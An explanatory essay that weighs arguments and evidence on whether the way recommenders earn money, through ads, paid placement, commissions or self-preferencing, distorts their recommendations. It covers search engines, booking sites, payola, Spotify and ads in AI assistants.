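# Can the Way a Recommender Makes Money Corrupt What It Recommends?

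## How recommenders are paid, and what a distorted recommendation is

A recommender is any person, company or system that selects or ranks options for someone else to choose from. Examples include a financial adviser who suggests a fund, a search engine that orders web pages, a travel site that sorts hotels, and an AI assistant that answers a question about which laptop to buy. The legal definition in the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, covers automated systems that suggest information to users or determine its "relative order or prominence", including in search results. The hotel-booking company Booking.com explains its business to customers in *How we work* (2025), where it calls its search results the recommendation system that people use most.

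Many recommenders are free to use and earn money from the sellers of the things they recommend. People have long worried that such recommenders may favour whoever pays. Whether they do depends on how sellers pay them, and whether that is bad for the user depends on what we compare the recommendation with.

### Who pays, and for what

A monetisation scheme is the way a recommender earns its money. Five are common, and a single company often runs several.

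The most familiar way for a recommender to make money is to sell labelled ad space next to its organic recommendations, which are the ones presented as chosen on merit. Google Search charges advertisers only when a user clicks their ad. Advertisers set the most they will pay for a click and, according to Google's *Cost-per-click (CPC)*, often pay less. Some AI assistants carry ads too. OpenAI began showing them to some ChatGPT users in the US in February 2026, as it announced in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

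Paid placement is a position in a list, page or answer that a seller obtains by paying. On Booking.com a property with an "Ad" badge has bought its spot in the search results. Comparison sites for loans and credit cards often run a bidding contest for the best positions, as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024). The bids, known in the trade as bounties, can be higher for customers of a particular type, and the fee may fall due on a click, an application, an offer or a sale. (The Bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's entry on the circular.)

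A commission is a payment the recommender receives from a seller when a user buys a recommended product. Booking.com collects its commission from the property after the guest's stay, and properties in its Preferred Partner programme pay a higher one. Affiliate fees are commissions that go to an outside publisher, such as a blogger who reviews products. Amazon pays affiliates a fee based on the sale price once an item bought through their link ships. Some deals also have a threshold. The CFPB gave the example of a lender that pays only if at least 1,000 applications arrive within 14 days. On day 13, with the count just short, the next application is worth far more to the recommender than any earlier one.

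With a subscription, the user pays at each renewal. The company earns nothing from any single recommendation, but a run of bad ones may lead the user to cancel.

Finally, a recommender can sell its own products to users and keep the margin. A site that compares credit cards may list a card of its own. Self-preferencing means favouring products that the recommender owns or has a stake in. This margin can be hard to distinguish from a commission. In the *Annual Report 2025* of Booking.com's holding company, "merchant" revenue covers bookings where the company handles the traveller's payment, and part of it is what the traveller pays minus what the company owes the provider.

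### The simplest model

One line is enough to show how money can enter a ranking. The system gives every option a score,

s = u + λr

and lists the options from the highest score down. Here u is the value of the option to the user, r is the revenue the recommender gets if the user takes it, and λ (lambda) is the weight on revenue. At λ = 0 the system ignores the money.

Hotel A has u = 10 and pays nothing, so r = 0. Hotel B has u = 8 and r = 5. A scores 10 whatever λ is, and B scores 8 + 5λ, so B's payment changes the order only when λ exceeds 0.4. B then ranks first, and a user who follows the recommendation gets 8 instead of 10.

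Now suppose B's u is 11. B leads at λ = 0 and at every higher λ. The recommender earns its 5, the user gets the better hotel, and the payment hasn't changed the recommendation. So a commission on a sale is not, by itself, evidence that the buyer lost out. To judge that, one has to know what would have topped the list without the commission.

Only differences in r affect the order. If both hotels pay a flat 5, both scores rise by 5λ and the order doesn't change. A percentage commission tilts the list towards more expensive options even when the rate is uniform, because 15% of a €300 room is €45 and 15% of a €100 room is €15. Rates also often vary by product. For reviews and videos that Amazon shows on its own site, Amazon's *Onsite Associates Program Commission Income Statement* sets the standard fee at 4% for luxury beauty products, 3% for furniture and 0.5% for toys and televisions. The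 writer of a gift guide therefore earns $4 on a $100 luxury face cream and 50 cents on a $100 toy, a difference that has nothing to do with the reader.

The formula also limits the harm. A worse option can outrank a better one only if the difference in value is smaller than λ times the difference in revenue. With λ = 0.5 and a revenue gap of 5, the user can lose at most 2.5 in value on a recommendation.

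Engineers do build systems this way. *Economic Recommender Systems* (De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach, 2023) reviews 135 papers on recommenders that use price and profit information to raise a company's profits directly. One formula in the review scores each item as δ times its relevance plus (1 − δ) times its profit, with δ between 0 and 1. Dividing by δ doesn't change the ranking and gives the formula above, with λ = (1 − δ)/δ. Hotel B ranks above hotel A when δ is below about 0.71.

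Other systems in the review multiply the chance of a purchase by the profit on it, which is much harsher on sellers who pay nothing. Hotel A, with r = 0, would score zero and rank below every paying hotel, however good it was. Several researchers therefore required an item to reach a minimum relevance before profit counts. Another design varies the weight on profit with the customer's trust, favouring profit until trust falls below a threshold and then returning to the most relevant items.

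A company can also end up with a λ that nobody chose directly. *Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations* (2016) models a feed that mixes organic and sponsored items, where the goal is to maximize clicks while keeping revenue above a fixed floor. The standard solution method puts a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, on the revenue constraint. This weight acts as λ, and it goes up when managers raise the floor.

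Some real sites say whether commission affects their rankings. Booking.com lists it among the things that can influence a property's position, but doesn't say how much weight it has. MoneySavingExpert (2019), a British consumer site, found that eight hotel-booking sites, including Expedia and Kayak, said commission may affect their rankings. Lastminute.com and Skyscanner told it that commercial agreements had no impact, which amounts to claiming λ = 0.

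### Distorted compared with what?

Distortion is the gap between what a recommender recommends and what it would recommend under a stated baseline. Two baselines are used, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

The no-payment baseline is what the same system would recommend if the payment did not exist and everything else stayed the same. Setting r to zero in the formula and ranking again gives this baseline. The informed-choice baseline is what the user would choose if fully informed about every option. It depends on suitability, meaning how well a product fits a particular user's needs, and not on the recommender.

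The two baselines agree in the hotel example only because it assumes that the system knows u. A real system has an estimate, û. Suppose an established kettle has a true value of 8 and an estimate of 8. A new kettle has a true value of 9, but the system gives it a cautious estimate of 6 because it has no sales history. Its maker knows the kettle is good, expects happy customers, and offers 5 per sale. At λ = 0.5 the new kettle scores 8.5 and goes first. This is a distortion against the no-payment baseline, since the payment moved the kettle up. But the payment also corrected the unpaid ranking and left the user better off by 1, so it is not a distortion against the informed-choice baseline.

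*Advertising as Information for Ranking E-Commerce Search Listings* reports a large experiment in which JD.com, a Chinese shopping platform, used sellers' propensity to advertise as an input when ranking new products. Both the platform and consumers benefited. New products lack the sales and clicks from which a platform normally judges quality, but if sellers of better new products tend to advertise more, their advertising helps the platform judge them. *Leveraging Information from Sponsored Advertising at Online Retail Marketplaces* (2019) starts from the similar premise that sellers know things about their products that the platform does not.

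That condition matters because the maker of a bad kettle with a high profit margin could have offered the same 5, and the formula would still have put that kettle first. If its true value were 3, the user would lose 5. A platform can also treat advertising purely as evidence, letting it raise û while λ stays at zero. The ranking then still differs from the one without payment, even though the platform gives its own revenue no weight.

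We need the no-payment baseline to judge whether money changed a recommendation, and the informed-choice baseline to judge whether the user is worse off. Showing that payment harms users requires both.

Economists sometimes use a broader standard that counts sellers as well. *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2024) calls a ranking unbiased if no other ranking would do better on some weighted sum of what consumers and sellers gain. Its formula has terms for price and quality and a separate bonus for products the platform favours, such as its own, and only the bonus counts as bias. By this definition, a site that ranks for the highest total sales revenue is unbiased, although its users would do better if it ranked on quality alone. A ranking can therefore be unbiased in this sense and still be distorted compared with what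 informed users would choose.

Neither baseline is easy to observe from outside. For self-preferencing, in *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, Haupt (2026) suggests asking whether the platform would give the same position to a comparable item from another seller. Researchers have compared the ranks of the platform's products with those of rivals that have similar recorded features. They have also compared sales of products at the same rank. If the platform's products sell worse, the platform has probably placed them too high. Reimers and Waldfogel ran both tests on data from Amazon, Expedia and Spotify, and the results differed and sometimes conflicted. They trust the sales test more, because shoppers may like a product for reasons that the data do not record.

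### Error, annoyance and secrecy

Three other faults are often called distortion. One is honest error, where the estimate û is wrong. The unpaid ranking of the kettles, for example, fell short of informed choice, but there was no payment whose removal would have fixed it.

Annoyance here means the time and attention that ads take from users. A page full of banners may be miserable to use without its recommendations being any different. Some engineers model annoyance as a separate term. *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds* (2026) scores a feed by adding up each item's monetisation value and engagement, then subtracting a penalty for exposure to ads. Separate rules cap the number of ads on a page, for instance at two, and set a minimum distance between them.

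Disclosure means telling the user that a payment exists or that it affected the recommendation, and secrecy is a failure to do so. A site that hides its commissions but ranks with λ = 0 has a disclosure problem but no distortion. Booking.com tells customers that commission can influence the order, but telling them doesn't change the order.

The CFPB was concerned with a narrower problem called steering, which means recommending an option because it pays the recommender more rather than because it suits the user better. The Bureau held that comparison sites could break the law by steering customers who reasonably relied on them. It was less worried about a site that takes money from providers but ignores the amounts when deciding placement.

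### Three routes for the money

Money can act on the ranking directly, on what appears beside the ranking, or on how a company designs and measures the system.

The ranking route is the λr in the formula, and Booking.com's use of commission is a plain case.

On the display route, payment leaves the organic order unchanged, but something else catches the user's eye first. Google says that it sells only ad space and that "no one can buy better placement in organic Search results". Even if that is exactly right, the user still sees the whole page, ads included. *Sponsored is the New Organic* (Gummadi, 2024) analysed Amazon search pages with 2 million organic and 638,000 sponsored results. Items that ranked below 100th place organically appeared as sponsored results above the top organic ones, and in most cases these top sponsored items were more expensive and of poorer quality. An organic list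 with λ = 0 is not much help to a shopper who buys the first thing on the page. Layout can also steer users without a separate ad slot. The CFPB's examples include a "featured" label and a design that puts the preferred product fewer clicks away.

The design route is the hardest to see. It includes the choice of what goes into the pool. Booking.com shows only properties that have a contract with it, so a hotel without one has no score for λ to act on. It also includes the choice of what to count as success, which De Biasio and colleagues say tends to follow the revenue model. An ad-funded company such as YouTube may aim for clicks, and a retailer such as Walmart may push its more profitable items. A subscription service such as Netflix may aim for engagement, because engaged customers tend to stay.

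In the hotel example, suppose the site trains its system to predict clicks. Hotel A is the better place to stay, but hotel B has the more striking photograph. The system ranks B first, even though λ = 0 and neither hotel pays the site. Setting r to zero and ranking again would reveal no distortion, because money influenced the ranking earlier, through the company's decision to train on clicks.

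## The case that payment distorts recommendations

The hotel example shows that a commission can put a worse option first, but not that commissions usually do. Critics of paid recommendations need an argument for that, and the strongest version has four premises:

1. Users rely on a recommender because they can't easily judge the options themselves.
2. Sellers pay different amounts, for reasons unrelated to the user's good.
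3. A recommender that responds to money at all will lean towards whoever pays more.
4. The lean is hard to detect.

When a recommender earns more from some options than from others and lets this influence what it recommends, its recommendations get worse. Users follow them anyway, because they can neither judge the options themselves nor detect the bias.

### Google's founders on advertising

Google's founders, Brin and Page, made a large part of this argument in 1998, while Google was still a prototype at Stanford University. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* describes how the engine worked and includes an appendix on advertising and "mixed motives".

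In Brin and Page's prototype of Google, the first result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. It ranked first because of PageRank, which scores a page by the number and importance of the pages that link to it. Brin and Page wrote that a search engine that took money for phone ads would have trouble justifying this result to its advertisers. From this and the history of other media, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

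They also thought that advertising could reward a search engine for returning poor results. They had noticed that a major engine did not return a large airline's homepage when someone searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad for that query, and an engine that showed the homepage for free might have lost the ad sale. More generally, they reasoned, the better the engine, the fewer ads people need to find what they want.

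The airline story is weak evidence, though, because search engines in 1997 were bad enough to miss a homepage by accident. Earlier in the same paper, Brin and Page report that only one of the top four commercial engines listed its own search page among the first ten results for its own name. Payment did not cause those failures. The appendix explains the incentive well but offers very little proof that anyone had acted on it.

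### What users can judge

People mostly ask for recommendations when judging for themselves would take too long or require knowledge they don't have, so they usually know too little to fully judge the recommendations they get. Brin and Page wrote that even experts find it very difficult to evaluate a search engine.

Some bad recommendations are harder to detect than others. Someone who gets a bad lunch from a restaurant app knows it by the afternoon, while someone who takes out an expensive mortgage may never find out what another lender would have charged. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev (2025) study a case in between, an "experience good", which buyers can judge only by using it. They give conditions under which a monopolist that makes personalized recommendations will recommend purchases that reduce welfare.

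Even after using a product, a user may not learn that a better one was available. A guest can have a pleasant stay at hotel B, worth 8, without finding out that hotel A, worth 10, was further down the list. Users can punish only the distortions they notice, which weakens the argument that recommenders must protect their reputations.

### Payments and the user's good

The most important claim in the argument is that payments are unrelated to the user's good, because it is the most open to doubt and the harm depends on it. If sellers of better products always paid more, the recommendations would still be fine, even with ignorant users, a greedy recommender, and a hidden bias.

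There is good reason to expect payments to favor worse buys, because a seller can't profitably pay more for a sale than it earns on it. If two equally good kettles each cost €20 to make, the maker who charges €40 can offer a commission of up to €20, while the maker who charges €30, whose kettle is the better buy, can offer at most €10.

Payments can harm users even if bad products are no more likely to pay than good ones. Suppose hotel A is better than hotel B by 1, each hotel tosses a coin to decide whether to pay 5 or nothing, and the recommender gives revenue a weight of 0.5. One time in four, B pays and A doesn't, so B goes first and the user loses 1. One time in four, A pays and B doesn't, but the user gains nothing because A would have gone first anyway. The user therefore loses 0.25 on average. More generally, when the recommender can only estimate quality and a payment adds no information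 to that estimate, giving the payment weight can't make recommendations better on average and will usually make them worse.

Payments sometimes add information, as in the JD.com experiment on new products. Brin and Page conceded something close to this when they wrote that some advertisers have a "genuinely new" product. How often payment tracks quality varies by market, so it can't be settled in general.

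In one respect, though, it holds almost everywhere, because hardly anyone pays a recommender to tell the user to buy nothing. If every hotel pays the same flat fee, they all rise in the ranking relative to staying at home. Suppose staying at home is worth 9 to the user, and the best hotel is worth 8 and pays 5. If the recommender gives payment a weight of 0.5, the hotel scores 10.5 and wins. Similarly, no phone company would have paid for the study of distracted drivers to be recommended, however well the companies' payments tracked the quality of their phones.

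### Sending users the long way round

Under the scoring formula, a recommender that gives money any weight will lean towards whoever pays more. It is harder to explain why a recommender would give money any weight when bad recommendations drive users away.

*Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007), a working paper later published in a journal, studies why businesses make consumers search more than they would like, which it calls search diversion. For example, supermarkets put bread and milk at the back. Shopping malls place their big-name stores far apart and put the top of one escalator at the opposite end of the floor from the bottom of the next. Owners do this because people spend money on the way.

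In their model, a recommender, such as a mall or a website, gives consumers access to two stores. Each consumer prefers one store, but only the recommender knows which. Each visit takes time and effort, and the amount varies from person to person. The recommender earns money on every visit. It chooses how often to send people to their favourite store first, and announces that choice. A consumer sent to the other store first may buy something there and then go on to the favourite.

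This example uses invented numbers to show how this can pay. Suppose 100 consumers each value a visit to the favourite store at 0.8 and a visit to the other store at 0.2, and their visit costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The favourite store pays the recommender 1 per visit, and the other store pays 3.

| | Always sent to the favourite first | Sent to the wrong store first half the time |
|---|---|---|
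| Consumers who use the recommender | 80 | 60 |
| Visits to favourite stores | 80 | 60 |
| Visits to the other stores | 20 | 40 |
| Recommender's revenue | 140 | 180 |

With honest directions, 80 people use the recommender, and only the 20 with the lowest costs also visit the other store. With diversion, 20 people stop using the recommender, but half of the remaining 40 who used to visit only their favourite store now pass through the better-paying one on the way, and revenue rises from 140 to 180. Someone whose visits cost 0.5 each still uses the recommender, but expects to gain 0.15 instead of 0.3.

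If the other store paid only 0.5 per visit, the same diversion would cut revenue from 90 to 80, and the recommender would do better to be accurate. The general condition for some diversion to pay is

b × [F(H) − F(L)] > a × (H − L) × f(H)

The recommender earns a when a consumer visits their favourite store and b when they visit the other one. The two stores are worth H and L to the consumer. F(x) is the share of consumers whose cost per visit is at most x, and f(H) measures how many consumers are on the edge of giving up. The left side of the condition is the money gained from people who now make an extra stop, and the right side is the money lost from people who leave. With evenly spread costs, the condition reduces to b > a, so the recommender diverts consumers when the less suitable store pays more.

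Hagiu and Jullien's model strengthens the critics' case because the recommender diverts users even though it is open about what it does and its users understand this. Hagiu and Jullien also suggest that the incentive to divert users is often strong in practice, because the most popular stores can demand good terms. For example, a mall may charge big-name stores low rent because they attract shoppers, and make its money from the smaller shops those shoppers pass.

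The harm is milder than in the hotel example because every user still reaches their favourite store in the end. A shopper who takes the first thing on offer would lose more. Diversion can also have benefits. The journal version, *Why do intermediaries divert search?* (2011), gives influencing what stores charge as another motive for diversion, and the working paper shows that this can push prices down. Stores also gain from visits that consumers would not have chosen to make, so the total gain can rise even when consumers gain less.

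Hagiu and Jullien (2014), in *Search Diversion and Platform Competition*, found that intense competition between platforms reduces diversion compared with a monopoly, while mild competition increases it. Charging users for access also weakens the incentive to divert them, according to Hagiu and Jullien (2013), in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*.

### Bias without bad faith

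Search diversion is a deliberate strategy, but many people who take money from sellers would sincerely say that they keep the money out of their judgement. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people can do that.

Their first experiment tested 139 professional auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor read five accounting cases with no clear right answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The gap appeared even though the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a criminal conviction.

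The second experiment measured private beliefs. The researchers put 112 people into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same description of a company for sale. The buyer and the seller each publicly put a value on it, and the agents publicly endorsed or corrected those figures. Then each agent gave an estimate that only the experimenter saw. The instructions asked for the most impartial figure possible, and an agent earned an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of professors.

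The agents' private estimates still favored their own side. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

The researchers also varied the agents' pay. Some agents got a flat $9, some got more if their side struck a better deal, and some might get a bonus from their client. Pay made no significant difference to the private estimates, which counts against the view that money is to blame. Agents on the flat fee sided with their client even though they gained nothing by it. In a third experiment everyone got the flat fee, and the gap between the two sides appeared again, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million.

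So the experiments support the idea that working for someone distorts private judgement, but not that higher pay distorts it further. With only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, the second experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The researchers suggest another reason why higher pay might not add to the distortion. People who took a side for money can tell themselves that they did it for the money, and so have less need to start believing in that side.

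The evidence has other limits. The agents may have given partisan figures in private only to be consistent with what they had said in public. Unlike real auditors, they did not risk a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. Each agent also served one client, while a comparison site takes money from many competing sellers and has less reason to be loyal to any one of them.

Still, the findings matter for recommenders that rely on human judgement, such as a financial adviser or a reviewer with affiliate links. They may also matter for automated ones, since people decide what a ranking system should aim for. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals fail to notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

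### Why the lean is hard to see

Brin and Page thought the worst bias was the kind nobody could identify. Their example was OpenText, a search engine that reportedly sold companies the top spot for particular queries. This caused an uproar, and OpenText did not survive as a search engine. But they expected the market to tolerate less obvious bias. They wrote that a search engine could slightly raise the scores of "friendly" companies and lower those of competitors, which would be very difficult to detect but could still have a significant effect on the market.

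The formula partly supports them. With a weight of 0.02 on revenue and a revenue gap of 5, a user can lose at most 0.1 on a recommendation, which is too little to notice. Over ten million such recommendations, users could lose a million in total. But a bias too small to notice also does little harm to any one person, and OpenText's fate suggests that a large one may not stay hidden.

The incentive to mislead is also stronger when consumers can't observe how accurate a recommender is. In Hagiu and Jullien's model, consumers know its accuracy, and a reputation for accuracy benefits the recommender. If consumers couldn't observe its accuracy, then whatever level they expected, the recommender would earn more by sending a few extra people to the wrong store, because nobody would stay away as a result. Hagiu and Jullien show that accuracy above one half can't last under these conditions, and with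 two stores one half is no better than choosing at random. This is true even when the less suitable store pays only 0.5 per visit, the case in which the recommender would choose to be honest if consumers could observe its accuracy.

Asking recommenders whether they are biased won't help much if the buyers' agents are typical, since those agents estimated their own bias at a small fraction of its real size. Researchers with enough data can detect bias better than users can, though their tests can conflict, as Reimers and Waldfogel found.

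A bias that is hard to detect could survive unnoticed, so failing to find one proves little. But the difficulty of detecting a bias is not evidence that it exists, and it does not justify critics in assuming that every paid recommender is biased.

### A current defender: Anthropic

Anthropic, whose AI assistant Claude carries no ads, made a version of this case in *Claude is a space to think* in February 2026. Its main example is a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would go through the possible causes, such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something. As in the driving study, the best advice may be something nobody sells. Anthropic accepts that helping the user and making a sale will often lead to the same advice.

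Anthropic's point about detection goes a little further than Brin and Page's. Search users are used to sorting paid results from unpaid ones, but they may have nothing to sort if advertising influences the wording of a single written answer. Anthropic adds that people tell an assistant more than they would type into a search box, and that an appreciable share of conversations with Claude are sensitive or deeply personal.

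The company objects even to ads that sit apart from the answer, because they would reward it for keeping people in the app when the most useful conversation might be a short one. It also argues that advertising incentives tend to grow once a company's revenue targets depend on them, citing the history of ad-supported products in general but no specific case. It offers no measurements of how ads affect an assistant's answers, and it allows that ads users choose to see might avoid some of the problems.

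Anthropic has a commercial interest in all this. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this revenue, for the first half of 2026, came from metered use of its models and from subscriptions, and that the filing includes no advertising product. Anthropic also has a small consumer audience to sell to advertisers. A forecast in Emarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* puts weekly Claude use at 5.4% of US internet users in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. So Anthropic gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would, and the refusal sets it apart from a rival that began showing ads in the same month.

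This is a reason to be wary of the argument's stronger claims, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Anthropic writes that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" when someone asks it to compare mortgages or running shoes, but a company that charges by usage has at least one other incentive, to increase usage. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* notes that the company's stock-market listing and heavy financial commitments could test its policy against advertising. Anthropic has left itself room to change the policy and promises to be open about its reasons if it does.

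## The case that paid recommendations can serve the user

Some defenders of paid recommendations reject the critics' central premise that what a seller pays has nothing to do with what is good for the user. They argue that sellers of good products have more reason to pay, or that a recommender can sell its space in a way that favours relevant sellers. Others think the critics are making the wrong comparison. Something has to determine which products get attention, and a price may do that better than favours or habit. Without ads, the recommender might also be worse, or might not exist.

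### Sellers who expect their customers back

In *Advertising as Information* (1974), the economist Phillip Nelson asked why a sensible buyer should take any notice of ads, given that sellers can claim almost anything. His answer depends on what buyers can check before buying. They can inspect the style of a dress, which Nelson called a "search quality", so a false picture gains the seller little. Canned tuna is an "experience good", because buyers can't taste it in the shop.

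Nelson thought buyers of experience goods learn little from an ad's wording beyond what the product is for. They can believe that Pepto-Bismol is a stomach remedy, but they have no reason to believe it is the most soothing one, because the maker of the least soothing remedy would claim the same. They can, however, learn something from the fact that a company pays to advertise at all.

Suppose two brands of tuna each make $1 of profit on a tin. People who try the good brand buy nine more tins on average, and people who try the bad brand buy one more. A new customer is worth $10 to the good brand and $2 to the bad one. If a recommender charges $5 for each new customer, only the good brand would profit from paying, so the better tuna goes to the top of the list even if the recommender has no information about quality.

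Nelson wrote a brand's profit as

(P − AC) × I × (1 + R) − A

where P is the price, AC the average cost of making one unit, I the number of first-time purchases, R the chance that a first-time buyer buys again, and A the cost of advertising. (In the tuna example, R is the average number of further purchases.) A higher R makes each first purchase worth more, so a brand with a high R has more reason to spend on A.

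Nelson had other reasons to expect advertised brands to be better buys. A company that gives buyers more for each dollar of cost wants to sell more, so it both advertises more and offers a better deal. Advertisers also look for the people their product suits, which is why the makers of an expensive, unusual soup advertise in the *New Yorker* and Campbell's advertises in *Good Housekeeping*. Buyers don't have to follow this reasoning to benefit, because those who naively believe a paid endorsement are, in Nelson's words, "deceived into doing what they should do anyway".

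Nelson's evidence was mostly indirect. In three issues of *Life* magazine from March 1972, six brands claimed to be the biggest in their class and none claimed a lower rank. Nelson took this as evidence that bigger brands offer better deals, but it could equally show that buyers like to follow a crowd.

But many purchases, such as honeymoons and mortgages, are rare. Without repeat purchases, a new customer is worth only the profit on one sale, so the maker of the overpriced €40 kettle can again outbid the maker of the equally good €30 one. Repeat purchases don't help either if buyers never find out how good the product is, as when someone takes a useless vitamin pill every morning for years.

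Later economists turned Nelson's idea into formal models, which set stricter conditions. Milgrom and Roberts (1984) modelled a new product whose maker can signal quality through a low introductory price as well as through ads, and their result depends on repeat purchases. In one of two models by Kihlstrom and Riordan, good firms end up with a good reputation whether they advertise or not. In that model, advertising signals quality only if making a better product raises a firm's fixed costs but not its cost per unit. If each good tin costs more to make, the bad brand earns more on every sale and may have just as much reason to advertise. Ramey's paper, also called *Advertising as Information*, describes conditions under which low-quality firms are the ones that advertise.

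Nelson partly answered the problem of rare purchases by counting sales that come through the recommendations of friends and relatives as repeat sales. Online reviews extend this to strangers. A bad review from a guest who will never return to Lisbon can still lose a hotel there many future bookings, so the hotel has a reason not to pay for guests it will disappoint. Reviews help with products like hotels and kettles, but the signalling argument gives little reassurance about products that buyers can't judge even after using them, because the reviewers can't judge them either.

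The argument also fits some payments better than others. The good tuna brand pays $5 and earns $1 on the first tin, so it gets its money back only if customers return. A hotel that pays a 15% commission out of the first booking is usually ahead at once, whatever the guest thinks of the room. Its commission shows that it has a healthy margin, but very little about whether guests come back. In JD.com's experiment, the useful signal was willingness to advertise, not to pay commission.

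### Auctions that reward relevance

A recommender can account for relevance when it sells placements, rather than relying on good sellers to outbid bad ones. In a quality-weighted auction, it ranks advertisers by their bid multiplied by their predicted relevance, usually the predicted click rate. Google, whose founders warned in 1998 that advertising would bias search engines, now sells its search ads this way.

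| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $4 | 2% | 0.08 |
| Y | $2 | 5% | 0.10 |

Y wins with a bid half the size of X's. In the standard version of the auction, Y pays just enough to match X's score, which is 0.08 / 0.05 = $1.60 a click. Out of 1,000 people who see the ad, 50 click it, and the site earns $80. If the site had sold the spot to the highest bidder at the next-highest bid, X would have won at $2 a click, 20 people would have clicked, and the site would have earned $40.

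The score is the income the site could expect if each advertiser paid its full bid. The site gives the user's interests no weight of their own, but it still favors more relevant ads because it earns nothing until someone clicks.

Bids can also reflect how many visitors a seller satisfies, which click rates don't measure. Suppose every advertiser earns $20 from each visitor who finds what they want. An advertiser that satisfies one visitor in ten can afford to bid $2 a click, and one that satisfies one in five can afford $4. Among ads with the same click rate, the higher bid then comes from the seller that satisfies more visitors, so users save time by starting at the top.

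This depends on sellers making the same $20 per sale, but margins are rarely equal. For example, two sellers might offer the same headphones. One makes $10 per pair and sells to 10% of visitors, so a click is worth $1 to that seller. The other charges $20 more and makes $30 per pair but sells to 5% of visitors, so a click is worth $1.50. If both ads get the same click rate, the second seller wins the auction, and users see the worse deal first.

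Clicks are a poor measure of what users gain, too, since a worse hotel can attract more of them with a better photograph.

A site can use better measures than clicks and refuse ads that fall short. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, designed a system that does this for ads inside an AI assistant's answers. The system builds an answer piece by piece, and each piece can draw on either an ordinary source, such as a Wikipedia page, or an ad. An ad is eligible only if its bid multiplied by its relevance is at least as high as the value the system gives the ordinary source. If that value is 0.09, an ad whose bid times relevance is 0.08 is excluded, and one at 0.10 is eligible. Another setting controls how far bids can shift the mix of sources from what relevance alone would produce.

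Han and Dai found that their auctions raised more revenue than an earlier method that draws only on sponsored content, and that the answers stayed closer to those the system gives with no ads.

Han and Dai's screen still depends on money as well as relevance. An advertiser with a relevance of only 1% passes it by bidding $9. The total they maximize includes the advertisers' gains and the value of ordinary content, but has no separate term for what the user gains or loses by reading an ad. An answer that stays close to the ad-free version is less distorted relative to the no-payment baseline, which is good, but that does not show that seeing the ad made anyone better off.

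### Payola as a price for airtime

Payola is the practice of secretly paying radio stations or their staff to play records. Its best-known defence is the economist Ronald Coase's *Payola in Radio and Television Broadcasting* (1979). As Sidak and Kronemyer summarise his argument in *The “New Payola” and the American Record Industry*, a station that plays a song is in effect advertising a company's record. Airtime is scarce, and payola puts a price on this advertising, which would otherwise have none.

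A station that plays 15 songs an hour has to turn down hundreds of others. If it can't take money for airplay, the presenter's friendships may affect the choice as much as the presenter's judgment of the music. If record companies can bid, the slot tends to go to the song whose owner expects the most extra sales from it, which will often be a song that people like once they hear it. The station also has a reason to refuse money for terrible songs, because it needs listeners in order to sell commercials.

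Reidel (2010), in *The FCC's Anti-Payola Enforcement*, goes further and argues that payola makes audiences better off, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, is punishing a useful practice. Reidel finds it odd that the insurer Geico and McDonald's can buy more airtime than Taylor Swift gets, while songwriters may not buy any for their songs without dealing with the payola rules. *Payola Case*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, recommends Josh Wright's analysis, which extends Coase's argument to the fees food makers pay supermarkets for shelf space. Wright was not surprised that music publishers would want to act together to stop payola, since it is a way of competing by advertising.

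But a record company's extra sales are not the same as a listener's enjoyment. A song may be worth a lot to its owner because a tour or a film depends on it. Listeners don't pay by the song, so a station learns that they are unhappy only when they switch off, and many people will put up with a dull song for three minutes. The secrecy is a separate complaint. US rules require broadcasters to disclose when someone has paid for what they air, and the argument about scarce airtime doesn't explain why the price has to be hidden.

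A defender can reply that secrecy matters less for songs than for most products. People can judge a song by hearing it, and someone who dislikes a paid-for song has lost only a few minutes. This is a fair point about one song but a weaker one about a whole schedule, because listeners never hear the songs that the paid ones replaced.

### Discovery Mode, a modern test

Streaming services don't run out of airtime in quite the same way, but each listener has only so many hours, and most services choose songs for them at least some of the time. Spotify sells influence over some of those choices through *Discovery Mode*. An artist or label marks certain songs as priorities, and Spotify adds this as a signal to the algorithms behind personalized listening, which makes a recommendation more likely but does not guarantee it. According to Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts*, the signal applies in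 Radio, Autoplay and several kinds of Mix, which are playlists made for one user.

Spotify charges no upfront fee for Discovery Mode. Instead, it keeps a commission on plays of a song in the parts of the service where Discovery Mode applies. A distributor's help page, *Spotify Discovery Mode Beta FAQ*, puts the commission at 30% of the recording royalties. Plays anywhere else earn the full royalty.

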